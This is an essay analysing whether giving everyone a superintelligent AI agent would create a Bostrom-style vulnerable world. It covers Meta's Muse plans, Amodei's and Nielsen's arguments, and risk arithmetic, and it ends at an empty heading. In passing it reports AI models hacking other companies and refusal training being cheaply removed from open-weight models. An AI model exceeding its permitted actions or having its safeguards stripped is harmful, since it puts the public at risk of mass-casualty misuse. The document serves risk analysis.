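# The vulnerable world hypothesis applied to universal personal superintelligence

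## What are the vulnerable world hypothesis and personal superintelligence?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing or global governance became far stronger than they have ever been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in 2019. Personal superintelligence is a newer, commercial idea. Meta proposes to give every person a superintelligent agent, meaning an AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains, which would work toward whatever that person wants. No company offers such a system yet.

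The vulnerable world hypothesis is relevant to personal superintelligence because Bostrom's worry is partly about how many people could use a dangerous technology. If a technology lets anyone cause mass destruction, it hardly helps that nearly everyone would choose not to. A plan to give everyone the same very powerful tool therefore raises the question of whether that tool is such a technology.

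### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to any special care in technology policy. Some peoples have fallen to inventions made elsewhere, as the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia did when Europeans learned to cross oceans in force, but no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention.

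To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a history in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In the real history, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". On a walk afterwards, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which reactors and bombs both depend. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the difficulty and expense of making either has made people much safer. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no other group was believed ever to have had one.

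In this version, Szilard first tries secrecy. But few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why they must, and explaining would spread the knowledge he wants to contain. Even if his friends kept the secret perfectly, the general progress of physics would soon put the method within reach of any inventive science student.

Suppose Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban publicly without revealing the secret, so the ban comes under heavy legal and political attack. If it survives, university physics departments close, and their former members try to guess what the danger is. Some guess right, and a few of those tell colleagues to impress them or publish because they think the ban is a mistake. Careless employees at the government laboratories leak information, and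 spies carry the secret abroad. Even if a country stopped every leak, foreign scientists would eventually make the same discovery.

The remaining option is to take away the materials, and Bostrom supposes that the political will for this arrives only after a few cities have been destroyed. Civilized life depends too heavily on metal to remove it. Governments can stop glass production, but old glass remains scattered around for a long time, and some people hide their batteries before the authorities can confiscate them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who are simply curious keep blowing up cities. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, while informant networks, police raids and summary executions enforce the ban on possessing the materials. In the worse one, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear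 weapons, and the knowledge of how to make them remains available to anyone who later relearns how to make sheet glass and generators.

The story is a thought experiment, so it proves nothing about any actual technology. Its conclusion also depends on Bostrom's assumption that no ingredient is scarce. Given that assumption, his reasoning seems sound. Secrecy, a ban or confiscation would each have to work on everyone permanently, and would fail if even a few of the wrong people got the bomb.

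### The hypothesis and its terms

In terms of the urn, the hypothesis is that at least one ball is black. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He attaches no number to "extremely likely". A vulnerable world could still avoid devastation, for instance by changing the default condition in time, so he is not predicting doom.

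The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it stands. Bostrom defines it by three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see vital security interests at stake.
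- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The standard for policing is very high. A police force that catches most murderers and prevents some murders falls well short of it, as presumably has every police force in history.

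An event counts as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. He uses a lower threshold because he wants to know when the consequences of staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Someone who distrusts government surveillance might well accept more of it to prevent a disaster far short of extinction.

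The paper also defines "technology" unusually broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ways of organizing people as well as machines. An arrangement such as giving every person a superintelligent agent could therefore qualify in principle. A vulnerability can also be temporary. The period of vulnerability to easy nukes would end if a later technology made it affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilization regressed so far that nobody could build the device.

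Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and says that arguing for it is not a primary purpose of the paper, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Anyone who applies the hypothesis to a particular technology still has to show that the technology is a black ball or would lead people to one.

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and gives each a nickname:

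- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, as two nuclear powers would if whichever struck first could expect to survive nearly unharmed.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each have an incentive to do some slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
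- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, so that people devastate civilization by accident, as they would if a physics experiment set off a process that consumed the planet.

Personal superintelligence is most directly relevant to Type-1 vulnerabilities, because it concerns what a very large number of private people could do. In a Type-1 case such as easy nukes, the motive to cause mass destruction can be extremely rare, as long as enough people have the means. Global warming, by contrast, is a problem only because ordinary motives lead so many people to contribute to it.

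### The proposal to give everyone a delegate

A delegate is a superintelligent AI agent that acts for one person and pursues that person's goals. The person is called its principal, as in law and economics. Meta uses the term "personal agent" instead of "delegate".

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the proposal in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta wanted to bring a personal superintelligence to everyone and let people direct it toward what they value in their own lives. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to others in the industry, that superintelligence would automate all valuable work under central direction and humanity would live off the output. He gave little detail, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (2025)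 interpreted this as a shift, since a year earlier Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a positive AI future. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a proprietary product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Meta's earlier, open Llama models.

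Zuckerberg described personal superintelligence more fully in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He writes that everyone will have an "exceptionally capable personal agent" that understands their goals and works on them around the clock, in areas such as health, career, finances and running the home. Everyone will also have a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, tools for starting a business, and the means to contribute to science. He expects new jobs such as the personal biologist, who uses superintelligence to formulate personalized treatments. This example bears on the vulnerable world hypothesis because a person who can design a treatment may also have some of the abilities needed to design something harmful.

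Free versions would reach billions of people, and those who wanted more computing power could buy it through an auction. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Zuckerberg does not address what happens if everyone nominally has access but some have more computing power than others. This inequality matters because what a delegate could do for its principal, good or bad, would presumably depend on its computing power.

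Meta's essay treats alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, as ensuring that agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". Zuckerberg adds that there are "important legal and safety boundaries" but does not list them, so it is unclear how far an agent would go for its user. He says that people should face restrictions only where necessary, and that AI companies should keep reducing the biological and chemical risks in their models and help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse them. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. On biology, he would rather control the production and distribution of harmful materials than the spread of knowledge. This assumes that the dangerous ingredients, unlike glass and batteries, will stay scarce. For overall safety,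 he relies on a balance of power among people who all have superintelligence.

Zuckerberg also wants a fully private mode, in which not even Meta could see what a person does with the agent. This is hard to reconcile with the other commitments. The agent could still refuse requests that Meta had trained it to refuse, but the company would struggle to help the police find someone who misused the agent if it couldn't read that person's sessions.

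*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes an early reaction from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something far more capable. Aguirre's worry is about delegates that disobey. The vulnerable world hypothesis raises a separate worry that would remain even if Meta solved the control problem completely, because a perfectly obedient delegate would also obey a member of the apocalyptic residual.

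Meta has released an agent and several models since the essay, none of them superintelligent. It launched the personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it "a first step" and describes an agent that can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate and make purchases, and that keeps working after its user has closed the app. At launch, Meta offered it only to people aged 18 and over in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), published on 12 October, presented the company's most capable models to date. In November, Deutscher's *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (2026) reported on another model, meant to make agents cheaper to run. The agent is now available in the European Union, according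 to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), published on 7 December.

### What "superintelligence for everyone" can mean

The phrase is ambiguous, and the danger depends heavily on how one reads it.

On one reading, personal superintelligence means a hosted service with rules, such as Meta's Muse. The agent runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it can suggest an action, but a separate system named Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. A company that hosts the agent can refuse a request, change the rules overnight or close an account. But Meta may see less in future, because at the launch it promised a confidential version for later in the year, in which only the user would hold the encryption key.

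"Superintelligence for everyone" can also mean a model with open weights. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and once they are published, anyone can run and alter the model without the developer's supervision. Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August, and of a much larger model on 15 October. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the larger model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it additional safety training because the weights would be open, and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological harm, and loss of control. But Meta also points users to software for tuning the model further, which can be used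 to undo the safety training, and no company can recall weights that people have already copied.

Meta has kept its best system, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Under Meta's current practice, access for everyone to its strongest model therefore means hosted access.

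Taken most literally, "personal superintelligence" means a delegate that obeys its principal without limit. Meta does not propose this, and the boundaries Zuckerberg mentions rule it out, at least on paper. But a superintelligence with open weights could become such a delegate if somebody trained away its refusals. This case looks most like a world of easy nukes, because the delegate would try to do whatever its principal wanted. With a hosted service, the company can block a dangerous request before anyone can act on it, which is already a little preventive policing.

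## Would a superintelligent delegate for everyone be like easy nuclear weapons?

A delegate is not a weapon. It could resemble an easy nuclear bomb only indirectly, by helping its principal find or make something that kills on the same scale. Whether it would do so depends on several claims about technology, AI and people, which public debate tends to run together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that speakers make in debates about AI risk. Three of the speakers reasoned roughly as follows: some people want to cause as much harm as they can, AI makes the means cheaper and easier to obtain, and so such people could bring about a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. This version leaves out whether the AI would agree to help and whether anyone could stop the attack. A fuller version has five premises:

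1. Somebody can find a means of mass destruction that is cheap to use. This is false if every such means requires something scarce, as real nuclear bombs do, or if the exceptions are so obscure that nobody will ever discover them.
2. A delegate supplies the knowledge and planning that would-be attackers lack. This is false if they mainly lack something else, such as materials or practical skill. If novices with an excellent AI adviser kept failing at the laboratory work, that would count against it.
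3. The delegate serves whoever directs it. This is false if every sufficiently capable delegate reliably refuses to help with mass destruction, even after people have tried to trick or alter it.
4. Some principals want destruction. This is false if nobody who had such a delegate would carry an attack through.
5. Defence does not stop them all. This is false if defenders could block every attack, or enough of them to keep the total harm below the level of devastation.

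If all five are true, giving everyone a delegate creates a Type-1 vulnerability, provided that "some principals" means enough principals. How many are enough depends on how much damage each could do.

### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom points out that the more destructive a single attack is, the less easy it needs to be for the world to count as vulnerable. In his "very easy nukes" case, anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This would definitely be a Type-1 vulnerability. One bomber probably could not devastate civilization, since building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities unnoticed would still be very hard. But hundreds of bombers might do it without needing to coordinate.

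In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability. Most cities might survive, although a well-resourced terrorist group would become much more dangerous. "Moderately easy bio-doom" also takes five semi-skilled people a year, but they make a biological agent that can kill billions of people from a single release. Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years in the default condition under this scenario, because only one group has to succeed.

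A delegate would move other technologies along this scale, mostly towards ease, rather than have a fixed place on it. Suppose a weapon now takes fifty experts five years to make. If delegates could do the experts' thinking, a few people might be able to make it in one year, which is about as easy as Bostrom's two moderately easy cases. Civilization might still cope if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but probably not if it were a pathogen that could kill billions. A delegate could therefore be dangerous without making any weapon as easy to build as the kitchen-sink bomb, and moderately easy bio-doom is a closer comparison than easy nukes.

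### A black ball, or a way of drawing one?

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, gives a reason to think that a superintelligence cannot itself be a black ball. He distinguishes an intelligence from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. An asteroid can kill without any intelligence, but an intelligence with no peripheral systems can't hurt anyone. Sotos notes that Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, and a million people died in 1937 and 1938, which the same brain could not have caused in Switzerland.

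On this view, the weapon would be the black ball, and the delegate would be a tool for reaching into the urn. Bostrom revises the metaphor by adding elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. He also replaces the single careful hand with a throng of prospectors, and universal delegates would let nearly everyone join them.

Bostrom defines technology broadly enough that the delegates could still be called a black ball, but the label matters less than how the danger can be prevented. Governments can concentrate on guarding the ingredients when the danger comes from a few known weapons, but guarding each new weapon as it appears may not be enough if billions of people have tools that keep finding more.

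In Sotos's model, the risk grows with the number of actors able to end civilization. A delegate for everyone could raise that number from thousands to billions, so the model implies that delegates could greatly increase the risk. Sotos concluded that superintelligence adds little risk, but he assumed a single superintelligence acting on its own account. He argued that many people can already engineer harmful microbes, so a superintelligence would be just one more dangerous actor among thousands.

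### Is there a cheap recipe to find?

The first premise requires the kind of technology that the physicist Michael Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", which is a simple, inexpensive, easy-to-follow recipe with which an individual or small group of typical education and resources could do catastrophic damage to humanity (*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, 2024). Nobody knows of such a recipe today.

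The absence of accidental catastrophes so far is weak evidence that a world full of superintelligent delegates would be safe, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at directed search. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a related point about ice-nine, a fictional form of water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes all the water it touches. Some people argue that ice-nine is presumably impossible, since the Earth has had water for billions of years and none has formed. Nielsen replies that the number of possible arrangements of water molecules is exponentially large, so random motion has tried only an infinitesimal fraction of them. Somebody who understood water deeply would look where a dangerous arrangement was likely to be. Nielsen does not think that ice-nine is likely to exist, but he argues that new weapons usually come from better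 understanding, which directs a search that chance would never complete.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one and would find the idea implausible. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that might spread across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable for a very long time without any reason to suspect it. Experts can be just as unsuspecting. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

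None of this shows that a recipe for ruin exists on Earth. As an alternative to Bostrom's view, Nielsen proposes a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He calls this a very rough converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis, with a continuum of positions in between. The two hypotheses are compatible as stated because they use different thresholds. If cheap weapons were bound to kill two billion people but could never kill everyone, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. For delegates, the important disagreement is over whether anyone will ever find a cheap recipe for ruin.

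All of history supports the friendly view. Nielsen himself also gives it some support when he remarks that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are too many for any amount of intelligence or computing power to search. A recipe could therefore exist and remain undiscovered, even in a world of superintelligent delegates.

Some candidates, however, do look destructive enough. Nielsen (2025) discusses mirror bacteria in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). These are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they would spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned the work. But nobody can yet make such an organism, so there is no cheap recipe for one now.

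Nielsen believes that people will probably find recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly hasten this. He admits that he relies largely on intuitions from scientific training, and he explains why examples are unlikely to settle the matter. A route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail does not take superhuman intelligence to discover, and anyone who could describe a new one has good reason to keep quiet. This is a fair explanation of why the evidence is thin, but it does not make the evidence stronger, so the first premise remains a plausible conjecture, most plausible in biology.

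### Ability and motive

Even if a recipe existed, someone would have to carry it out, and the people able to do so have rarely wanted to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that this has been an important protection. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but usually lacks the skill to use anything deadlier than a gun. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated.

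Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of these attacks used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even these people could not make or obtain one. Seiichi Endo, an Aum Shinrikyo member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola and failed.

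Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would bring ability and motive together, more by coaching people than by revealing secrets. He compares this coaching to technical support, where an expert helps a non-technical person through each step and works out what went wrong, except that it would last for weeks or months.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 (an invented figure) can cause mass destruction, and that this ability is unrelated to the desire to use it. Giving everyone the ability would then multiply the number of people with both the ability and the desire by 100,000. If able people are less inclined to mass murder than others, as Amodei suspects, the multiple would be larger.

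Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict the negative correlation. Amodei replies that we would see this even if the correlation holds, because when a successful attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, however rare they are among those who would like to try. The reply is logically sound, but it also means that the education of known terrorists is little evidence either way. Instead of such evidence, he offers the prediction that once these attacks no longer require skill, many less able people will attempt them, as they already do with school shootings.

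Amodei takes more seriously the possibility that people with the motive would not bother. A biological attack could take months, might well infect the attacker, and does not suit the fantasies of many violent people. He thinks this protection is weak, because ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have been very patient and because one attack could be enough. A delegate would weaken it further, since it could work around the clock and do most of the tedious planning by itself, leaving its principal only the physical steps.

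Amodei traces his argument to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay that Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wrote for *Wired* in April 2000. Joy (2000) observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and remarked that people were lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Self-replication worried him most, because an engineered organism or a tiny robot could make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

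More than 26 years later, nobody has carried out an attack of the kind Joy feared. Perhaps he was wrong to think that knowledge would be enough, or perhaps the relevant knowledge was never as available as it seemed. Amodei argues that although anyone can download a genome, the internet lacks some key steps and much of the practical know-how. If he is right, a delegate would give everyone, for the first time, the knowledge Joy thought they were about to have.

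### What intelligence does not supply

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that knowledge alone is often not enough to build a weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee in the 1970s that a crude bomb would be very simple to make for anyone with the fissile material. According to Nielsen, his remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built them, perhaps because the material was still out of reach. This counts against the premise that knowledge and planning are what attackers lack.

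No law of nature requires this scarcity, however. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. Bombs cost far more to develop because fissile material is hard to make, but a discovery could in principle change that. A delegate cannot create plutonium from nothing, but it might help somebody find a cheaper way to produce it.

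Materials are a weaker barrier in biology. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Zuckerberg's plan to control harmful materials rather than knowledge would require suppliers to be much more careful.

Practical skill is harder to assess. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific expertise. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough sarin in the cult's possession to kill over four million people. Yet its attacks killed dozens at most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the cult to argue that AI could let terrorists carry out attacks that previously only states could manage. Nielsen similarly worries that superintelligence would increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence".

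The case suggests that a group can have recruits, money and chemicals and still fail through incompetence. It is less clear that advice would have fixed this. Some of the cult's mistakes were presumably in planning, where a delegate would help a great deal. Others may have come from clumsy work or nerves, and people can carry out even perfect instructions badly. Experiments can measure how much AI advice helps novices. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) judged that AI was reducing the talent, materials and time that serious threats require, but did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. It added that this might only reflect the technology available at the time.

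Time is also a barrier. Sotos points out that some things cannot be made quickly however brilliant the planner is, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox. This example overstates the barrier, because smallpox is contagious and an attacker would not need a dose for each victim, but his general point still applies to research. Nielsen reports that some people doubt even an army of super-Einsteins would speed up science very much, since science depends on many facts that people have to observe, sometimes over long periods. Nielsen himself expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. Amodei cites a 2024 report that put the creation of mirror bacteria plausibly one to a few decades away, but thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might create them much faster.

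Unequal computing power would also limit what most delegates could do, and a free one under Meta's plan might never have enough to discover an unknown weapon. But following instructions for making a weapon takes far less computing power than discovering how to make it. A rich principal or a well-meaning laboratory might make the discovery. Bostrom imagines an academic laboratory publishing a result, and a popular blogger then explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction. A delegate could work that out for its principal without the blogger. Scarce computing power would therefore delay the first discovery but do little to stop people from using it afterwards.

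### Robots and hired hands

A delegate would not have to rely on its principal to do physical work. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to order materials, direct experiments, and control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. He adds that AI systems could pay large numbers of people to act for them in the physical world. A principal with no laboratory skills might therefore hire a company that has them, or several companies that each do a harmless-looking part of the work.

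Hired services would get around the need for skill, but they would involve other people, who could ask what an order is for, refuse it or call the police. Bostrom suggests using this safeguard for DNA synthesis, by having a small number of closely monitored providers offer it as a service so that members of the public do not own the machines. The safeguard would be only as good as the companies' checks. A superintelligent delegate would probably be good at inventing cover stories, so companies might have to check what the customer is ordering as well as the reasons given.

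Privately owned robots would be more worrying, because they would do whatever their owners told them unless their makers had built in restrictions. If general-purpose robots became as dexterous as skilled technicians and no more expensive, someone building a weapon would largely no longer need practical skill or accomplices. They would still need scarce materials, and they would still have to wait for cells to grow and experiments to run. The second premise therefore seems likely to become truer as robots improve, though more completely for biology than for nuclear weapons.

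### Would it help anyone who asked?

Today's hosted models refuse some requests from the people who direct them. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons and runs a separate classifier that detects and blocks dangerous answers. Amodei describes these classifiers as highly robust, but concedes that people can trick any model into ignoring its training. He also suggests that the protection may not last because of its cost, which in some models is close to 5 percent of the total cost of answering users. When he wrote, nothing required companies to keep the classifiers, so a company could save money by removing its own and leaving everyone else to bear the risk.

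Nielsen thinks refusals are unstable for a deeper reason. Understanding the world as well as possible is a clear goal that can be tested against reality, but people will always disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. Armed forces and idealists who value open knowledge will want different limits on what systems share, and some of them will want no limits at all. Removing somebody else's limits can also be cheap. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic pathogens.

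This shows that people can easily remove refusals from a model once they have its weights, but not that anyone could build an unrestricted superintelligence from scratch, which would presumably cost far more than a few hundred dollars. The third premise is therefore much closer to true of open weights than of hosted delegates. But the argument requires only one sufficiently capable model without refusals, provided that people could copy it and afford to run it. Developers could avoid this by never publishing the weights of such a model, but every developer in every country would have to agree, and nobody could be allowed to steal a copy. Szilard has much the same problem in Bostrom's story, because even if his friends agree not to publish, other physicists will eventually have the same idea.

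## How many malicious or reckless people would it take?

Suppose that a cheap means of mass destruction exists, and that everyone has an AI delegate willing to help them use it. The risk of catastrophe then depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. The calculation is simple, but nobody has good figures for either quantity.

### The basic calculation

Let N be the number of people with delegates, p the share of them who attempt mass destruction in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. There are then N·p attempts a year. Each fails with probability 1 − s, so if the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − s) to the power N·p. When s is small, this is almost exactly exp(−N·p·s). Therefore:

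chance of at least one success in a year = 1 − exp(−N·p·s)

The product N·p·s is the average number of successes per year.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If one in a million of 8 billion people tries each year, there are 8,000 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, there are on average 0.8 successes a year, and the chance of at least one is about 55 percent. Keeping that yearly chance to 1 percent would require a success rate per attempt, s, of about 1.3 in a million, or about one in 800,000.

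If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one success over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Keeping the risk over the whole century to 1 percent would require an s of about one in 80 million.

If each attempt has a small probability s of succeeding, it takes about 0.69/s attempts to reach a 50% chance of at least one success. That is about 6,900 attempts if one in 10,000 succeeds, and 69 if one in 100 does. If half of all attempts succeed, a single malicious person is enough to reach a 50% chance.

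Bostrom's figure does not quite fit the formula, because it is the share of people who belong to the residual, whereas p is the share who act in a given year. If each member tried only once in 50 years, there would be 160 attempts a year instead of 8,000. With s at one in 10,000, the yearly chance would fall to 1.6 percent, though over a century it would still be about 80 percent. But if a cheap weapon appeared suddenly, many people who had been waiting for one might try in the first year.

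### One attack or hundreds

The formula gives the chance of devastation only if one success is enough to cause it, as with a pathogen that could kill billions. People who bomb cities would need many successes, since reaching 1.2 billion deaths would take 300 attacks that each killed four million people.

Suppose there are 8,000 attempts a year and each succeeds with probability s. If s is 0.01 percent, the chance of 300 or more successes in a year is effectively zero. If s is 3 percent, an average year has 240 successes, and the chance of 300 or more is only about one in 10,000. If s is 4.5 percent, the average is 360 and the chance of 300 or more is above 99.9 percent. The risk therefore stays negligible until s approaches 3.75 percent (300 out of 8,000), then rises steeply.

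This makes the two kinds of weapon very different to defend against. Civilization might survive a year in which defenders failed to stop 100 city bombers, although it would be the worst year in history, and governments would have time to respond before the total reached 300. With the pathogen, defenders would have to stop every attack.

### Why a smaller residual helps so little

Making fewer people want destruction, for instance through better psychiatric care, may reduce the danger only slightly. Bostrom argues that even halving the apocalyptic residual would probably cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

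His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a new black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is then equally uncertain. Suppose this number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning k orders of magnitude, and that this range includes the actual size of the residual. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new size and the old one. That interval spans log10(2), or about 0.3, orders of magnitude, so the probability of devastation falls by 0.3/k. This is 10 percentage points if k is 3 and 5 points if k is 6. Bostrom's own range, from a million deaths per attacker to the whole world population, covers nearly four orders of magnitude, so the fall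 is almost 8 points.

This is compatible with the yearly formula because the two calculations answer different questions. Bostrom asks whether the residual is large enough to devastate civilization at all, and leaves out how long it would take. In the yearly formula, halving p nearly halves a small risk, for example from 1 percent a year to about 0.5 percent, which nearly doubles the average wait for a catastrophe. The extra time is valuable if someone uses it to develop a defence, but otherwise the catastrophe is only delayed.

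The same reasoning makes Bostrom's conclusion less sensitive to errors in his guess that the residual is one in a million. If the true residual were ten times smaller, the probability of devastation would fall by 1/k, or between 17 and 33 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but it would not eliminate the problem.

### How long would civilization last?

Sotos, the physician who thinks superintelligence adds little risk, had earlier built a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). It estimates how long civilizations survive once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to end them. Its two parameters are the number of people with that power and, roughly, each person's chance of using it in a given year, which reflects psychology and society. The civilization's expected lifetime is less than one divided by the product of the two.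 For example, if 1,000 people had the power and each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of using it, civilization could expect to last less than 100 years.

Sotos estimated the first parameter using data from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. Even with optimistic values for the second, he calculated that human civilization would have a median survival time of decades to centuries. If the risk is constant, a median of 35 years means a risk of about 2 percent a year, and 350 years means about 0.2 percent. If everyone had a delegate and the average were 0.8 successes a year, as in the first example above, the median would be about ten months.

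He also calculated that after 80 times the median, only one civilization in 10^24 would survive, because the number of survivors would have halved 80 times. He offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that humans have found no sign of other civilizations although the galaxy seems to have room for many. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already proposed that every species that reaches space soon learns to engineer its own genetics, and that some individual then designs a pathogen that kills everyone.

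Our failure to detect other civilizations is poor evidence for either paper, because it has many other possible explanations. The long-range result also assumes that the risk stays constant for 80 median lifetimes and that no civilization finds a defence in that time. This assumption matters less for the coming decades. The PubMed estimate is more doubtful, since publishing research in biology is very different from being able to end civilization. Sotos's first parameter may therefore be much too high for the present.

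### How many people would try?

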